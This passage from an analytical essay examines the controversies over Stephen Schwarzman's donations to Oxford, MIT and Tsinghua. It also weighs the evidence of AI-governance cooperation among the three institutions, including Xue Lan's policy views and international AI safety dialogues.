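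Under the guidelines, Oxford would reconsider an accepted gift only if it could not reasonably have known about the problem when it took the money. Oxford could have known that Farha and Deva had written to Schwarzman before the announcement, and that The Intercept's Brazilian edition had investigated the port in 2016.

Critics also objected to Schwarzman's closeness to Trump. He chaired the president's Strategic and Policy Forum, a group of business advisers, until it broke up in 2017. The UCU noted that he was an adviser when Trump restricted travel from several mainly Muslim countries. Blackstone's spokesman told Cherwell it was misleading to imply that Schwarzman had any role in immigration policy. Jacob, citing Politico, wrote that Schwarzman had advised Trump on immigration among other subjects. Outsiders cannot easily check which account is right, because such advice is private. Cherwell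 corrected one of its articles to make clear that Schwarzman had not spoken in favour of the travel ban.

### Protests at MIT

Brian Keegan, an MIT graduate who taught at the University of Colorado, started a petition six days after MIT announced Schwarzman's gift. In *Remove Stephen Schwarzman's name from MIT's new college of computing*, Keegan (2018) asked the university to remove the name and return the money. He objected to Blackstone's ties to Saudi Arabia, whose agents had killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi earlier that month. The kingdom's investment fund had committed $20 billion to Blackstone. Keegan reasoned that Blackstone would earn fees on this money, that some of the fees would reach Schwarzman, and that some of his pay would reach MIT. The petition attracted 148 supporters.

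In February 2019, 18 students, alumni, faculty and staff published *Celebrating war criminals at MIT's 'ethical' College of Computing* in The Tech, MIT's student newspaper. They raised concerns about the Saudi money, Trump and California housing. They also criticised MIT for inviting Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, to speak at the college's launch. They held him responsible for secret bombing in Cambodia and Laos and for supporting dictators in Chile and Indonesia. They asked MIT to cancel the celebrations and apologise for the invitation.

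MIT went ahead, and Kissinger spoke on 28 February. About 150 people protested outside at the peak, according to The Tech's *Protesters gather against College of Computing celebration*. Organisers of a teach-in that week had started a petition asking MIT to keep defence-industry money out of the college and withdraw Dan Huttenlocher's appointment as dean. It gathered 157 signatures.

Huttenlocher sat on Amazon's board, and another article in The Tech asked how a college could teach ethics in computing under a director of one of the largest technology companies. His conflict of interest was more direct than Schwarzman's, since a dean helps run the college and a donor does not. MIT kept him as dean.

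MIT's provost, Martin Schmidt, said the launch would let many voices explore the social effects of AI, according to the Associated Press' *Group At MIT Wants A Celebration For A New College Canceled* (2019). A Blackstone spokeswoman said the subject "should transcend politics". *MIT Is Dedicating a College to Stephen Schwarzman* (Dobush, 2019) reported that MIT's president had already refused to end the university's own Saudi ties. After that decision, MIT could hardly have rejected Schwarzman for his.

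Schwarzman told the Yale Daily News that "small groups of naysayers" were common in university philanthropy. He said that minority views deserved a hearing but that administrators and trustees were responsible for the institutions and supported the projects.

### Changes to the gift rules

MIT accepted Schwarzman's money without a proper system for vetting donors, as its dealings with Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender, made clear. MIT News reported in January 2020 that the university had no policy on controversial donors when it took Epstein's gifts. The executive committee of MIT's governing board said then that MIT still lacked a clear and comprehensive gift policy. Two committees delivered final recommendations a year later, and the president set up a group to advise on carrying them out, according to The Tech (2021). The Epstein scandal, rather than the protests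 against Schwarzman, prompted these reforms.

Oxford also changed its rules, though nothing connects the changes to the campaign. In 2019 it exempted about 700 organisations from review for funding of up to £5 million, according to Cherwell's *Lack of transparency*. The committee declined 12 per cent of potential donations in 2021/22. In July 2022 the university's Council approved its *Guidance for accepting University research funding and donations related to fossil fuels* (2022). Under the current rules, donors linked to that industry need credible plans to reach net zero emissions.

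The union did not get the elected body it wanted, because Council still appoints most of the committee. Oxford accepted Schwarzman's later additions to the gift. Under the guidelines that Christ Church copied, Oxford is expected to approve further gifts from an approved donor unless circumstances change. If that rule still applied, the original decision would have made the later gifts much easier to approve.

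### Academic freedom at Tsinghua

Tsinghua itself raises more serious questions than its donor does. It is a state university, and the Communist Party supervises teaching and research at Chinese universities. In March 2019 Tsinghua suspended Xu Zhangrun, a law professor who had published essays criticising Xi Jinping's policies, and it dismissed him the following year. His case shows the risks for Tsinghua's academics, but it is only indirect evidence of what people can say in the Schwarzman Scholars' classes.

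The programme's backers may also have reasons to be cautious, because companies and investors that do business in China have an interest in staying on good terms with its government, which has owned part of Blackstone. The best defence of the programme is that living in China teaches students things about the country that they could not learn at home, even if some subjects are hard to discuss openly.

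### Whether the money is tainted

Some of the money very probably came from the Blackstone businesses that critics object to, but nobody has worked out how much. Blackstone also earns money for many other people, including members of retirement systems that cover more than 31 million American pensioners.

Danny Dorling, an Oxford geographer, told the Yale Daily News that accepting the gift suggested to students that greed could be rewarded. Peter Salovey, then Yale's president, had warned in 2017 against political tests for donors, because it would be hard to know where to stop. His worry applies better to the objections about Trump than to those about tenants, because a university can ignore a donor's politics and still ask how he made his money, as Oxford's guidelines required.

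Returning the money would not have helped tenants directly, because Schwarzman would have kept it. But Masters (2019), a Financial Times columnist, pointed out that many such donations are tax deductible, so the public helps pay for the donor's name on a building. She also noted that Schwarzman had defended a tax break that benefits firms like his, and suggested it might be fairer if he paid more tax.

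### Whether Schwarzman could steer research

Schwarzman influenced which subjects the universities took up. He suggested AI ethics to Oxford. At MIT, the philosopher Sally Haslanger complained that "big money" was deciding which questions researchers asked. When EdSurge put the critics' concerns to Schmidt, he replied that Schwarzman had been one of the strongest voices for considering the college's effects on society. Schmidt meant this to reassure people, and the influence he described may well have been good, but his reply supports Haslanger's point that a donor had helped to set the college's priorities.

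There is much less evidence that Schwarzman influenced appointments or findings. Neither the Oxford campaigners nor the MIT protesters named a researcher he had chosen or a result he had changed, but this proves little because most of them were writing before the new institutions had done much research. Fooks (2026), in *Back to the Future*, is more useful evidence because she wrote after the Oxford centre had opened. She strongly criticised his involvement in the projects he funds but did not name such a case either.

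Oxford has a rule against donors interfering in appointments. In its Donor Charter, the University of Oxford (2024) promises to keep donors informed about appointments they fund, but reserves the right to choose candidates and run the selection. The charter is a general policy, and Oxford has not published its agreement with Schwarzman, so outsiders cannot check whether he has any special rights.

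A donor can also affect research without asking for anything. Academics who hope for another gift might avoid writing about private equity or the data centres that Blackstone owns. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, although they could compare the topics studied at the Institute for Ethics in AI with those at similar institutes that have different donors.

### Whether the gifts improve his reputation

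René Christian Moya, a housing campaigner, told Jacob that Schwarzman was "buying some of Oxford's prestigious reputation". Fooks reported that Schwarzman's name is above the centre's door, his portrait hangs near an entrance, and he received an honorary British knighthood in 2024 for services to philanthropy. Some press reports have also given him extra credit for the ethics institute by overstating its share of the gift.

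The gifts have also drawn attention to the complaints against Schwarzman. They led student newspapers at Oxford, MIT and Yale to cover Blackstone's business in detail, and The Independent called him a "Trump-supporting billionaire" in its headline about the Oxford gift. Nobody appears to have measured what people thought of him before and after the gifts, so it is hard to know which effect is larger.

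Public opinion may shift in Schwarzman's favour with time. A writer in The Oxford Blue argued that people now associate the carmaker Lord Nuffield with the Oxford college he founded and forget how he treated his workers. The writer suggested leaving donors' names off buildings. Oxford can remove a name later, as it did with its Sackler Library after the Sackler family's part in the opioid crisis became notorious.

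## Whether the three institutions have worked together on AI

A limited search found no AI programme that Tsinghua, MIT and Oxford all run together, though one may exist without much publicity. The universities have smaller links on AI, mostly through departments and institutes that Schwarzman did not fund.

Universities can work together in several ways. From the strongest link to the weakest, they are:

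- A signed agreement or jointly funded programme, which commits the institutions themselves, often for years.
- Joint publications, which show that researchers worked together, even if their universities did nothing to arrange it.
- People who hold posts at both institutions, or who move from one to the other and bring their ideas and contacts.
- Shared events, which may lead to something more but often last only an afternoon.

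It also matters which part of a university is involved. An AI paper by an Oxford engineer and a colleague at Tsinghua, for example, is no evidence that the Institute for Ethics in AI has worked with Schwarzman College.

### MIT and Oxford

The philosopher Milo Phillips-Brown moved to Oxford after leading efforts at MIT to create ethics teaching for science and engineering students. The University of Oxford podcast *Ethics in AI Education* described his appointment as a result of the Institute for Ethics in AI. His new job included teaching ethics in Oxford's computer science department. The Institute gained someone who had worked on a problem that the MIT College of Computing also works on. But universities often hire from one another, and his move did not commit MIT to anything.

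John Tasioulas, the Institute's first director, also invited speakers from MIT. The economist Daron Acemoglu spoke at an online colloquium on the economic impact of AI in October 2022 and at an Oxford workshop on AI, work and democracy in May 2024, according to the university's events listing, OxTalks. In June 2024 Tasioulas and Josiah Ober of Stanford hosted the Lyceum Project, a conference in Athens whose speakers included the Greek prime minister and two MIT professors, Fotini Christia and Costis Daskalakis.

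The Athens conference probably brought together two institutions that Schwarzman had funded. Daskalakis is a computer scientist, and the College of Computing shares responsibility for MIT's computer science department. Acemoglu's field, economics, is outside the college.

Even so, Tasioulas hosted speakers from many universities besides MIT. OxTalks lists 39 events that he hosted between October 2022 and February 2025. Three had speakers from MIT, and others had speakers from Harvard, Columbia and Carnegie Mellon. It lists no speaker from Tsinghua.

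### Oxford and Tsinghua

In September 2025, eleven students and academics from Oxford met colleagues from Tsinghua in Beijing and then Bali to discuss AI and the future of humanity. The Oxford Prospects and Global Development Institute, which is linked to Regent's Park College, led the Oxford side and described the event in *Oxford-Tsinghua Dialogue Explores the Future of Humanity and AI*.

Each Oxford student joined a Tsinghua student and a professor in a small group, and the students reviewed one another's papers. One Oxford undergraduate wrote about whether a language model's morals match those of the country it comes from, and another student wrote about how unevenly countries share AI's benefits and environmental costs. The organisers encouraged the students to publish their papers. This was more substantial than a series of speeches, although student drafts still fall short of joint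 research.

The Dialogue does not seem to have involved Schwarzman College or the Institute for Ethics in AI, the two institutions that Schwarzman paid for. Neither OPGDI nor Regent's Park College's *Oxford-Tsinghua Dialogue Explores the Future of Humanity and AI* (2025) mentions them. The dean of Rixin College, a different college at Tsinghua, spoke at the opening. Brian Earp, one of the Oxford lecturers, had spoken at a seminar that Tasioulas hosted in 2023, but that is a very weak connection.

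The Institute for Ethics in AI has shown some interest in working with Tsinghua. In January 2025 it held a two-day colloquium for early-career researchers, which Caroline Green hosted with Luise Müller of the Freie Universität Berlin. Ward wrote in *The Oxford-Berlin Workshop on AI Ethics 2025* that the second day's workshop was meant to encourage collaboration with MIT, Stanford, Tsinghua and Berlin.

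The ten speakers on that second day came from Oxford, the London School of Economics, Harvard, Yale, and universities in Germany, Denmark and Australia. None came from MIT, Stanford or Tsinghua. Their subjects included what makes deepfakes wrong and whether an AI system could have interests that matter morally. The Institute for Ethics in AI later posted write-ups and photographs of the colloquium but did not announce a follow-up with MIT or Tsinghua. The workshop is therefore evidence that the Institute wanted to work with those two universities, but not that it has.

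### Xue Lan's two posts

Xue Lan, the dean of Schwarzman College, is involved in much of Tsinghua's work on AI governance. He heads the university's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), which Tsinghua approved in April 2020, and chairs China's National Expert Committee on AI Governance. I-AIIG says it studies theory and policy on global AI governance and provides "intellectual support" for China's part in it.

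I-AIIG and Schwarzman College are separate institutions that share a dean. I-AIIG does not name a funder in its description of itself, so it is unclear whether it has received any of Schwarzman's money. The stated purpose of his Tsinghua gift gives no particular reason to think it has.

In a July 2026 interview with People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, Xue divided the risks of AI into misuse, loss of human control, and damage to society as more people use it (translated in the China newsletter Pekingnology, 2026). Loss of control worried him most. He said people must keep ultimate control of AI and never leave value judgements to it. He also wanted to avoid a stage at which AI systems improve themselves without human engineers.

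Xue thinks AI needs more than better technology to be useful. In a 2026 speech, published that year as Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance*, he compared AI to the car, which changed society only after countries built roads, wrote traffic laws and set up insurance. He said AI similarly needs computing infrastructure, rules on who is liable when it fails, and public trust.

Xue used American trucking as an example of how society can also slow a technology down. California officials had told him that self-driving vehicles were technically ready for long motorway routes, but they did not expect rapid adoption because the drivers' unions were opposed. Schwarzman had used the same industry in 2019 as an example of jobs at risk.

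### The Capitol Hill discussion

Xue made his case for international cooperation to an American audience at the end of April 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders invited him to a panel on Capitol Hill. The other speakers were Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, and Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. In the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, Sanders thanks the two Chinese guests for being up at seven in the morning, so they were evidently speaking from China.

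Xue said that international efforts to control AI were fragmented and not effective enough, because nobody fully understands the risks, the technology changes faster than the rules, and political rivalry makes it hard for the leading countries to agree. He rejected the idea that the United States and China are in a race. He suggested that they start with safety, because "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe".

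According to I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), his practical proposals included common safety standards and emergency protocols. He also wanted the two countries to help poorer ones gain access to AI.

When Sanders asked what China was doing about the risks, Xue described an approach of acting quickly and correcting mistakes later. The government writes rules for new products such as language models as they appear, and tries to identify risks together with companies. It reserves heavy punishment for clear dangers to the public. Xue said the system still had weaknesses.

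These proposals resemble the global compact Schwarzman called for in 2020, but this does not show that either man influenced the other. Xue's emphasis, like Schwarzman's, depends on his audience. He talked to Sanders's audience about what the two countries have in common, but in People's Daily he praised Xi Jinping's foresight and said there was little reason at present to expect more from the United States.

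The panel included people from MIT and Tsinghua, but Sanders arranged it, and Tegmark, a physics professor, was not representing the MIT College of Computing. Schwarzman also talked about AI with MIT's president at a meeting about the Tsinghua programme. That conversation mattered more because it helped lead to a gift, but it was not cooperation between the universities either.

### AI events at Schwarzman College

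Schwarzman College scheduled a symposium on AI for 27 September 2018, less than three weeks before Schwarzman announced his gift to MIT. Xue was due to present the English edition of a report comparing AI development in China and other countries. The college invited executives from Siemens, Hitachi and Microsoft to discuss it.

Schwarzman College's later events included a May 2025 talk, *International AI Governance*, by Fabrizio Hochschild-Drummond, a former UN official. In April 2026 the technology investor Kai-Fu Lee was the guest at the college's *AI in a Multipolar World*. Both events were for students and staff of Tsinghua and Peking University, with 100 seats for the first and 70 for the second.

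In February 2024, Schwarzman Scholars also held an evening in London called *AI and Current Affairs* with Tsinghua's British alumni association, which included a panel on AI ethics and governance. The announcements for these four events do not mention a speaker from MIT or Oxford.

Events like these give students some knowledge of AI policy but do not produce research. The programme may have more effect through its graduates. It has had more than 1,300 in ten years, according to Times Higher Education's *Have Schwarzman scholarships helped change views on China?* (2026). Xue told the magazine that graduates face a world in which AI, climate change and political rivalry make one another worse. The magazine did not report how many work on AI policy, so the size of this effect is unknown.

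### Links among all three

People from all three universities have taken part in the *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a series of meetings at which scientists sign joint statements about extreme risks from AI. A copy of the dialogues' website, *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, lists Xue, Tegmark and Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They may not all have attended the same meeting.

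Only Xue's part in the dialogues involves an institution that Schwarzman paid for, because he appears as dean of Schwarzman College as well as head of I-AIIG. Trager's initiative is separate from the Institute for Ethics in AI. Tegmark appears as a member of an MIT centre that studies brains, minds and machines.

Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, connects Oxford's institute and Xue's more directly. He is a fellow of Oxford's Accelerator Fellowship Programme, and I-AIIG lists him as a member of its Academic Committee. But Russell is one of the best-known researchers in AI safety, so both institutes had good reason to want him whoever their donors were.

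Of the three institutions, Oxford has come closest to planning cooperation around their shared donor. Ward wrote that an International Collaborative Fund helped pay for the January 2025 workshop. The fund was to pay for travel, workshops and visiting speakers over three years, and one aim was to make use of work across "the network of institutions supported by Stephen Schwarzman" and by another donor, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. Ward did not say how large the fund was or give an example of a project with MIT or Tsinghua.

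The Accelerator Fellowship Programme, which is meant to bring outsiders to Oxford, could also have connected the three institutions. The Stephen A. Schwarzman Foundation helps fund it, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Revolutionising AI Ethics*. But the announcement lists no current post at MIT or Tsinghua for any of the first four fellows. One of them, Joy Buolamwini, earned her doctorate at the MIT Media Lab, which is outside the MIT College of Computing.

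Schwarzman took part in an Oxford webinar on AI and human rights in December 2020, with Tasioulas, the vice-chancellor Louise Richardson and the journalist Thomas Friedman. OxTalks does not list the organiser, and none of the speakers represented MIT or Tsinghua.

### Cooperation with other partners

Tsinghua's AI governance institute (I-AIIG) has closer links with universities that have no connection to Schwarzman's gifts. Its main event is an annual forum, which began in December 2020 with about 70 guests and support from the UN Development Programme, according to I-AIIG's *International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2020*. The National University of Singapore convened the 2024 forum with Tsinghua and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. In 2025 the same three universities held it with the University of Melbourne, according to Tsinghua University's *International AI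 Cooperation and Governance Forum 2025* (2025).

I-AIIG's *Agenda of the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2025* (2026) lists no speakers from MIT or Oxford. Russell gave a short address at the first plenary session, which Xue moderated. The forum was held in Melbourne, and most of the other speakers came from Australia, Singapore and China.

I-AIIG's *International Cooperation Network* includes the Technical University of Munich, which has its own institute for ethics in AI. That institute's director, Christoph Lütge, is on the speaker list HKUST published for the 2023 forum. Elsewhere, I-AIIG names Cambridge and Carnegie Mellon as close partners. Neither of I-AIIG's partner lists includes MIT or Oxford, but both end with "etc." and so are incomplete.

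Tsinghua signed an agreement with the United Nations University to set up a centre at I-AIIG for the ethical development of AI, according to appliedHE's *United Nations University and Tsinghua University Establish Beijing Hub*. I-AIIG also held an event with the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance during the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026.

Schwarzman's three gifts had no shared programme when he announced them. Another Oxford donor, the Australian charity Minderoo Foundation, did plan one. It gave Oxford money for an AI governance fund that the Institute for Ethics in AI runs. TORCH's *Minderoo-Oxford Challenge Fund in AI Governance launched* explained that the fund would support Minderoo's own network of experts from leading universities, which had a five-year programme and three research themes.

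### Political obstacles

Americans who work with Chinese researchers on AI can expect political criticism, as the reaction to Sanders's panel showed. Fox News reported that Sanders was drawing scrutiny for "cozying up" to Chinese officials, and The Washington Post called his idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy. According to Pekingnology, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard. A university that depends on federal research money has reason to take such views seriously.

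The two governments are also building support for different approaches. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* described China's ambition to create alternative institutions for AI governance. In July 2026 China launched one of them, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in Shanghai. Xue supports it and says it complements the United Nations. An American university could find it hard to work with him on governance without seeming to take a side.

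But these obstacles do not rule out all contact. The United States and China were preparing talks on AI safety for September 2026, according to Pekingnology. And the Oxford students who went to Beijing in 2025 discussed philosophy and ethics, which is less likely to reveal technical secrets than work on building AI systems.

The MIT College of Computing and the Institute for Ethics in AI both work on the ethics of computing, but the known links between them are slight. Rivalry with China cannot explain this either, because the US and Britain are close allies. A likelier reason is that Schwarzman made the two gifts separately and each institution could find the colleagues it needed elsewhere.
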